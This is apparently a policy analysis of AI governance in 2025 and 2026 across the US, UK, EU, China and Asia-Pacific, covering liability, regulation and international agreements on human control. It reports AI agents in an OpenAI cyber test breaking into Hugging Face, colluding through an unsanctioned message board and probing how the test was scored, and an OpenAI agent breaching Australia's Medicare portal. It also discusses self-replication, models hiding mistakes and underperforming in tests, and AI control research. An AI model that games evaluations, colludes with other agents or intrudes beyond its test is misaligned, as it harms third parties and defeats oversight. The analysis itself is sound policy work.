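In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. In August the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This resembles the specification gaming that the White House described in 2023, except that the agents also damaged another company's security.

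California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case raises questions that the federal documents leave open.

This case avoids some of the difficulties that the sepsis patient's family would face. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so no hospital or supplier shares the blame. An outside evaluator has already investigated, which reduces the usual problem that only the developer knows what happened. A 2025 California law also bars defendants in civil cases about harm from AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If that law applies here, OpenAI could not escape responsibility by showing that nobody had told the agents to attack.

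OpenAI could still dispute that the attack was foreseeable, arguing that no reasonable developer would have expected hundreds of isolated agents to find each other and cooperate. California could answer that researchers and the federal government had warned for years about systems that pursue a score in unintended ways. Official warnings like these may therefore serve as evidence of what a careful company should have known, even when they create no legal duty.

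If Congress had enacted the March recommendations, the ban on state regulation of AI development might have helped OpenAI in the case. OpenAI could have argued that a state suing over the safeguards used in testing a model is regulating AI development, which only the federal government may do. The protection against penalties for a third party's conduct would probably not have helped, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

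## 2025 and 2026: the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, that it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. The previous government had avoided making that promise. By December 2026 Labour had still not introduced a bill. The European Union already had such requirements and kept them, but it postponed much of the rest of its AI Act and dropped a separate proposed law on AI liability.

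### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The new government's main AI document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, was about growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote it as an independent report, published in January 2025. Ministers replied the same day, endorsing 48 of the 50 recommendations in full and two in part, according to *The Law and AI*, from the law firm Edwin Coe. In *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells described a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

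Under the 2021 strategy, officials were to take general AI seriously because it might be dangerous. Clifford also took rapid progress seriously, but for its economic and strategic importance. He expected AI to dominate economic performance and national security by 2029 if it kept improving at the rate of the previous five years, so he recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to secure a British stake in frontier companies. Horizon scanning was meant to make government more aware of AI safety in 2021, whereas Clifford wanted a team to follow what AI could do so that departments could use it.

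His most relevant recommendation on catastrophic risk was to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, including its "foundational safety" research. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* lists it alongside several recommendations on sector regulators. These called for the government to fund the regulators' AI skills and for the regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. Only a year earlier, ministers had asked the same regulators which AI risks they saw in their fields.

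Clifford's doubts about sector-led regulation were the opposite of those in the government's 2024 consultation response. He worried that regulators would be too cautious. If they were, he suggested, a central body might issue trial licences that overrode sector rules and take on liability for the products it licensed. If the triage software had such a licence, that body would have to pay the sepsis patient's family. The proposal would do nothing about developers whom sector regulators cannot reach. In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the plan contained "little action on mitigating AI risks".

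The British state uses a separate process to decide which emergencies to prepare for, and that process is also poorly suited to advanced AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It treats AI as a long-running influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency. If officials thought there was a 5 percent chance of losing control of an AI system in three years' time, the assessment would exclude that risk because of the date, however bad the result.

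Mengesha and colleagues would instead ask what a government could do in many scenarios. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally order a shutdown. In a trial of the method, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. The ratings were incomplete and relied on the team's own judgement, so the figure mainly illustrates how one missing capability could make a whole response fail.

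### The AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This narrowed the institute's remit, which had originally included testing for bias and discrimination, but the remit still covered loss of control over AI.

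Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million. The British contributors included the research funder UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science. Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also took part. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The institute announced its first 60 projects, in eight countries, the same month.

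The Alignment Project asks how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how developers can build a system that does not try. The first question concerns AI control. The second is the alignment problem proper, and the project invites specialists in fields including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science to work on it.

Complexity theory is relevant because it has long studied how a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger problem-solver. Suppose a model summarises a patient's records and a doctor has no time to read all 400 pages. A second model, rewarded for finding omissions, points to a diagnosis on page 212 that is missing from the summary. The doctor can confirm the omission by reading only that page. If the method worked generally, a model that hid its mistakes would do badly in training, because the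 opposing model would expose them. However, a dishonest model might spread an error over so many steps that nobody, including its opponent, could locate it. Whether a set of rules can prevent this is partly a mathematical question, which researchers can study before a dangerous system exists.

The fund puts alignment research at "backed by money", the highest of the five levels of treatment, although the British government did not include the fund in a national strategy. The sum is modest. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average, and the whole fund is about a ninth of the £250 million that the 2021 strategy listed for AI in the health service. Some of the money comes from companies whose models the research may show to be unsafe. That is a reason to watch who chooses the projects, but not to refuse the money, since these companies create the problem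 and can afford to pay for work on it.

### Two committees ask for a law

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that the sector-led approach was right. But in September 2026, after more than a year of work on the subject, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator.

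Its main reason was that British law applies to the wrong companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems, although the deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find a fault. The hospital with the triage software is in this position, as was the accountancy firm in the government's 2024 example. The committee also argued that people often don't know AI has affected them, so they cannot complain, and that a faulty system can harm many people before anyone notices.

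The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that regulators cannot test a system before its release or prevent the release, and that developers deal with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the data protection and equality regulators confirmed that they have no power to refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance, Computer Weekly reported. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which are also profitable and useful, and said no developed country would leave that industry without its own regulator.

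Under the proposed bill, duties would increase with the risk. Everyone in the supply chain, including the developer, would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The most far-reaching proposal, quoted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), would prohibit developing or providing AGI and superintelligence that "risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control.

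Because this ban covers development, it would apply to a model still in its developer's laboratory, which EU law largely does not. Its effect would depend on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator required to show that an unfinished system would escape control would almost never succeed. If developers instead had to show that their systems would stay under control, none could do so for a very capable model with present methods, and the ban would stop all such work in Britain until alignment research had advanced considerably. Placing the burden on developers is a defensible policy, but it is a much larger decision than a list of banned practices suggests.

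Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more closely at frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law, from missing definitions of acceptable risk to inadequate liability. One gap is insufficient controls on what companies do with a model internally before they release it. The committee wanted several measures together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It also acknowledged the limits of any national law, because firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

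Ministers had not settled their position on AI safety rules. In June a peer told the House of Lords that the government was legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the Commons committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

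### The Prime Minister's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026, 16 months after the Alignment Project began, the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's central finding that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for more capable systems.

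The letter mainly concerned companies' use of AI to build more AI. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI building better AI with no human intervention. The institute was uncertain how far or how fast this would go. It warned that AI could advance faster than people could measure what models can do and test safeguards. It also warned that each generation of AI would increasingly shape the next, so a model that had learned to hide its mistakes might help train its successor.

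The US National Science and Technology Council described the same process in 2016 and concluded that it should have little impact on current policy. Burnham made the process his main reason for acting. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called it "a dangerous tipping point" and said nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. Most of the guardrails correspond to gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had found in Britain's own arrangements twelve days earlier.

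| Guardrail for the Compact | Related gaps in Britain |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | No power to halt deployment; weak controls on use inside the developer |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | No duty to report incidents; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | No legal right of access to models; no independent check of safety claims |
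| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

The first guardrail combines alignment with control more plainly than any earlier British document does. Under Burnham's plans, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the prime minister will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but the money has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing. The announcement gives no separate sum for testing or alignment research.

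Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order has some merit because a British law would have little power over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, and companies could keep their best models out of Britain to avoid it. But G20 leaders will not meet to agree the Compact until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The United States also may not agree. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham first proposed a single set of global principles at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

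Britain could also close several of the ten gaps without anyone else's consent. It could require companies offering frontier models there to report incidents and let the institute test the models, much as the EU already requires reports and can demand access. Such a law would not undermine the Compact, and might give Burnham a working example to show the other members. Bletchley shows the risk of relying on international agreement instead. Its 28 signatories agreed in 2023 that problems of control could be catastrophic, but three years later Britain still depended on companies' goodwill to test their models.

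Only the original core of the sector-led approach remains. The government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, and companies that use AI still answer to them under data protection, equality and consumer law. The regulatory position of the clinic, the bank and the school in the earlier example has therefore not changed since 2024. Ministers no longer argue that sector regulators are enough to oversee the developer of the model all three use, but they have not given that role to another authority.

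### The EU's two attempts at liability

The European Commission proposed two laws on liability on the same day in September 2022, and only one survived.

The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved that someone was at fault, and that fault had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it did unless the defendant proved otherwise.

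Under the directive, if the hospital had skipped a check that the triage software's instructions required, the sepsis patient's family would not have had to explain how the missed check led to the low priority rating. They would still have had to prove that the delay killed her. If the hospital had done everything correctly, as in the original example, the directive would not have helped them, because they would have had no fault to prove. The directive was much weaker than the strict liability that the European Parliament had requested in 2020.

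The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it that October. Critics had argued that the directive overlapped with the AI Act and with new rules on defective products. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Negligence claims about AI therefore remain subject to the national laws of the 27 member states, which differ on what a victim must prove.

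The survivor is the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. For software, it changes the 1985 rules in several ways:

- Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.
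- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. A court also has to consider a system's ability to keep learning.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. This can include the developer of a model inside someone else's software.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they refuse or if the product broke mandatory safety rules.

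The family could now sue both the triage company and the developer of the model it used. They would have to show that the product was defective, but not first find out which of the two caused the error. If the hospital had installed the software in 2025, however, the old rules would still apply unless a later update had changed it substantially.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The bank's rejected applicants could not claim under it, so the withdrawal of the other directive leaves a larger gap in cases about fairness. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Developers of opaque models may well try this defence. It should not succeed merely because nobody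 can guarantee a model's behaviour, since testing may be able to reveal a fault even when no method can rule it out. The directive also does not require manufacturers to have insurance, so a company could still cause far more damage than it could pay for.

### Loss of control in the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but its articles do not explain how. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. It names four risks that every developer of such a model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to having one's goals changed among the possible sources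 of loss of control.

A developer that signs the code undertakes to proceed in five steps:

1. It describes levels of risk in terms of what a model can measurably do, and decides which levels are unacceptable.
2. It tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, normally with outside evaluators, and takes precautions against a model that deliberately does badly in tests.
3. It compares the results with its limits, leaving a margin for error, and does not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.
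4. It reports its assessment and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office when it puts the model on the market.
5. It reports serious incidents quickly. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the first report is due within five days.

This means that the developer of the model that hides its mistakes has to look for deception before any clinic or bank buys the product. No British regulator can require this. The first step is the weak point because each company sets its own limit and has a commercial reason to set it high, although the AI Office can object. The tests also have to work on models that may recognise that they are being tested.

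OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines, on 2 August 2026.

### Delays to the AI Act, and the Apply AI strategy

The EU kept that date but postponed others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems.

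| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and marking schoolwork | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

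The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing what counted as compliance. That is a real problem for a small firm that sells essay-marking software, but the delay leaves pupils, patients and borrowers without the protection the rules were meant to give them. The delay also weakens the new liability rules for a time, because a court cannot presume that software is defective for breaking requirements that do not yet apply. Medical device law still applies, so the sepsis patient's family would still have a standard to cite.

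AlgorithmWatch had feared that distant catastrophes would distract governments from present harm. In the EU, the duties on catastrophic risk took effect on time, while the rules on ordinary discrimination and error were delayed. The delay came from industry pressure and unfinished standards, not from any special concern about superintelligence.

The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 is the EU document that most resembles a national AI strategy, and it is mostly about adoption. The Commission wanted companies and public bodies to consider AI first when solving problems, and set aside about €1 billion from existing programmes to encourage this in fields such as health care, manufacturing, energy, farming and defence. For example, health care would get screening centres that use AI, and small firms would get advice from local innovation hubs.

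The strategy treats advanced AI as something for Europe to build. The Commission proposed a Frontier AI Initiative to bring companies and researchers together on more capable European models, much as Clifford had proposed a British stake in frontier companies. It also gave companies help complying with the AI Act, including a service desk that answers their questions. The Act would require a European laboratory that built such a model to test it for loss of control, so the EU is funding the development of models that it also restricts.

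## 2025 and 2026: China and the Asia-Pacific

The Chinese government also promotes advanced AI while warning about it, but different bodies do so in separate documents. The State Council and the national legislature want AI in every part of the economy. The fullest official discussion of AI escaping human control comes from technical bodies under the internet regulator, which issue only non-binding advice.

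### China's plans for adoption

China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) in August 2025, telling every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. It wanted smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but did not explain what the percentages measure. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates the work.

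The AI Plus document does not mention AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk, and it uses "alignment" only to mean making different sets of rules and standards consistent. In one paragraph on the dangers of AI systems, the State Council named opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It called for monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system, but did not assign this work to a ministry. It also wanted more tolerance of trial and error in the use of AI, but did not discuss who would compensate people harmed by the errors.

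In March 2026, China's legislature passed the *15th Five-Year Plan* for 2026 to 2030, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan repeats much of AI Plus but adds that China will explore "pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which reviews all 30 references to AI in the plan, reports that the term "general AI" had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023.

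The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading when Beijing used the term in 2017 but no longer is, because the five-year plan lists general-purpose large models separately. This is a good argument about what the term means, but "exploring pathways" is still a weak commitment.

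Analysts disagree about how strong China's ambition to build AGI is. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts AGI among the Chinese government's goals and describes a race with the United States. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious" and notes that the five-year plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. In her account, the push comes mostly from scientists and companies. Many of them expect human-level intelligence to require a body that learns from the physical world, which would take longer than the software-only route that American laboratories favour. One such scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. The five-year plan's wording is compatible with both views.

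In the five-year plan, the government promises stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments and risk management over an AI system's whole life. It also says it will "explore" rules on the liabilities of developers, operators and users. Such rules could help the sepsis patient's family a good deal, since they would have to choose between these parties, but a promise to explore rules does not help them yet. The only concrete AI risks the review found in the text were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

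China does not seem close to passing a general law on AI. In March 2026 the legislature's leadership promised only more "legislative research". The same review predicts that the government will keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as it did when it revised the Cybersecurity Law.

### China's documents on risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025, about three weeks after AI Plus. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it is a technical document of the standards committee TC260, and the national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the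 framework.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning about loss of control: AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, creating "risks of vying with humanity for control". The same list includes self-awareness, although a system could do all the other things without it. An appendix of principles calls for human control and value alignment.

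The proposed defences are less convincing than the warning. For extreme situations, the drafters recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control", but neither would do much against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the scenario in the warning.

The framework also covers the risk of terrorists using AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its drafters wanted developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. This precaution is sensible for open-weight models, because users can retrain a model to stop refusing requests more easily than they can supply knowledge it never had. It protects less against misuse of systems that look up documents while answering, a danger the drafters pointed out.

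They also saw that a defect in an open-weight model can spread to every product built on it, as in the example of the clinic, the bank and the school. The framework's only remedy for this is to better assess how such defects spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

The framework's most original idea is its method for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A very capable model in its developer's laboratory would score low on use and spread but high on intelligence, so this method could identify a danger that sorting systems by use would miss, depending on how the three factors are combined. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading, which sector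 regulators are supposed to adapt to their own fields. China's approach to AI risk is therefore partly sector-led, although the internet regulator also has binding rules.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the American AI Action Plan, is mainly about development. Its 13 points include shared infrastructure, better data and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk testing, emergency response, more investment in research and better interpretability, which could contribute to alignment. But the plan does not mention AGI, loss of control or catastrophic risk, and it addresses its requests to "all parties", so no particular government or company has to do anything. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued a further plan for international cooperation, which covers eight areas, including data,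 computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

| Chinese document | Most serious risks it names | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Opaque models, hallucinations, bias | All provinces and ministries, with the NDRC coordinating |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | The government; no body named for AI risk management |
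| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Loss of control; weapons of mass destruction | Nobody by law; advice for developers, providers, users and regulators |
| Global Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse of AI, in general terms | "All parties" |

Of these documents, only Framework 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks, and it contains no orders to officials. Sheehan and Singer think it is meant mainly for Chinese readers rather than foreign ones, because the government released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and the first edition led quickly to domestic standards. Within four months of that edition, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed, and some, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. The framework may therefore be an early sign of binding rules. But control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing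 still gives development more weight than risk. China's treatment of loss of control counts as a stated position on the five levels of treatment.

### What Washington and Beijing mean by "human control"

President Xi Jinping twice raised human control of AI with President Trump in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the talks led to a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

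An incident channel could be very useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, the Chinese government might take it for an attack by the American state. A quick call could explain what had happened, but officials in Beijing would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, to believe the explanation. The American government could also make that call only if the company told it about the break-in.

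The leaders met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global AI regulation there, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The two governments then gave different accounts of what they had agreed about control.

The American account came from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and concerned only the military. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

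China's account of the agreement was broader than Bessent's. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that China described an agreement to keep AI "always under human control", which would cover a company's model as well as a weapon. A missile defence system that fires by itself might be acceptable under Bessent's version, if shooting down one missile is not a "major" action, but would be hard to reconcile with the Chinese one. A commercial model that copied itself out of a laboratory would breach the Chinese version but fall outside Bessent's.

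Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. One can happen without the other. For example, a weapon may follow its orders but act too fast for anyone to supervise.

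The understanding on military AI appears in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text, a general in either country cannot know whether a person has to approve every strike or only switch the system on. By contrast, the White House recorded in writing in November 2024 that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

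### South Korea and Japan

South Korea chose a cross-sector law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that supply AI for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending must manage risks, give explanations and allow human oversight. Developers of very large systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. A decree sets the threshold for these duties on developers at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Biden's 2023 order.

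The maximum fine in South Korea is only 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million. Officials can also order a Korean supplier to correct a violation or suspend the service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

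Korea's AI Basic Act leaves compensation to the country's general law. Under the Act, suppliers of high-impact AI should try to assess its effects on basic rights beforehand, and public bodies should give preference to assessed products. A bank that lends to two groups would have a reason to examine its approval rates for each, but the Act would not require it to equalise them.

The South Korean government openly wants AGI. In early 2025 the science ministry proposed a programme worth about one trillion won (roughly US$700 million) to research core AGI technology. The country's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 and has a legal basis in the AI Basic Act. Alignment is one of many subjects the institute could research.

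Japan's law of May 2025, by contrast, is meant to promote AI and imposes no fines. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate uses of AI that violate people's rights, then give advice. Existing regulators and voluntary guidelines, whose principles include fairness, cover everything else. The law defines AI by its ability to substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement, which would include AGI, but it creates no separate duties for more capable systems.

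Under this law, Japan's Cabinet adopted a basic plan in December 2025 to make the country the easiest in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan would also greatly expand Japan's AI safety institute, to about 200 staff, similar to Britain's. This would give the institute more people to study advanced models, but no power to make developers cooperate.

Neither document would help the sepsis patient's family. Japan's product liability law covers only physical goods, not software sold by itself, so the family would have to prove that someone was negligent.

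### India and New Zealand

India's technology ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They advise against a separate AI law for now and rely on existing laws and sector regulators. A new governance group would coordinate the regulators, and India's AI safety institute would advise. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, along with others such as malicious use and discrimination, and recommend human oversight. This goes further on advanced AI than India's 2018 strategy did, but the guidelines are not binding.

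On liability, the committee proposed a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and the care it took. As in 2018, the emphasis is on careful conduct. A developer that had tested the triage software thoroughly would probably owe little, even if the software's error caused the patient's death. The committee included "Fairness and equity" among seven principles but again gave no way to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

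New Zealand's strategy of July 2025 aims to persuade firms to use AI. The government promised light-touch regulation based on the OECD's principles and existing law on privacy, consumer protection and human rights, including discrimination. It mostly left building large models to other countries. Alignment research has no obvious place in this strategy, although New Zealand had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns about problems controlling AI, only nine months earlier.

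New Zealand has an unusual advantage in compensating injuries, though it is unrelated to AI. A public scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, including failure to treat in time, regardless of fault. The sepsis patient's family could claim without establishing whether the nurse, the hospital or the developer was to blame, but they would still have to show that the delay killed her. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme therefore compensates victims but weakens developers' incentive to be careful, since public money covers the cost of the mistake. It does not help the bank's rejected applicants, who have no physical injury.

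### Australia and the Medicare breach

In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left them out and relied on existing laws and regulators. Its main new safety measure was an A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems, track their risks and advise regulators. The plan gives the testing of advanced AI the highest level of treatment, but the funding is more clearly for evaluation than for alignment research.

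Relying on existing law is reasonable for several ordinary harms. Australian consumer law already counts computer software as goods, so the sepsis patient's family could sue the manufacturer over a safety defect without proving carelessness, though they would still have to show that the software was defective. Discrimination law would apply to the bank.

The approach faced a harder test in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

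Relying on existing laws works only if those laws apply to the right organisation. Australia's data breach rules require whoever holds the personal information to report a breach, which in this case was the government's side. But an organisation can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and the company whose agent broke in had no equivalent duty as its developer. Hacking offences are also hard to apply, because they depend on what a person intended, and perhaps nobody intended this break-in.

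The AI Safety Institute could have tested the agent beforehand only if OpenAI had given it access. Even a good test might have missed the behaviour, so Australia also needed a rule for what happens afterwards. A duty on developers to report their agents' intrusions within days would have imposed little burden and would not have required a definition of AGI. If the duty covered only "serious" incidents, a company might decide not to report a breach with minor effects, even though minor effects are weak evidence of what the same agent could do on another day.

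By November the Australian government was preparing tougher rules. The breach had done little damage, so this is some evidence that governments can wait for warnings and then respond. But the government did not know for three months that it had received a warning, and a more capable agent could have done much more damage in that time.

### Wanting AGI and planning for its risks

The Asia-Pacific documents only partly support the idea that governments that want to build AGI think hardest about its dangers. South Korea has both an AGI research programme and a legal duty to manage the risks of very large systems. China also wants to explore AGI, but its detailed discussion of losing control is in voluntary guidance. India named loss of control in guidelines that are mostly about AI already in use. Australia and New Zealand both depend largely on foreign models, yet only Australia's plan came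 with money for a safety institute. With so few countries, any apparent pattern could easily be due to chance.

A country's ambition in AI could also either strengthen or weaken its regulation. A country with frontier laboratories has engineers who understand the risks and can explain them to officials, as Alibaba and Huawei employees could when they worked on China's framework. It also has more to lose from slowing those laboratories down, which may help explain why South Korea combined a demanding duty with a tiny fine. A country that only buys AI gives up less by regulating, but it has little influence over the developer, as Australia found.

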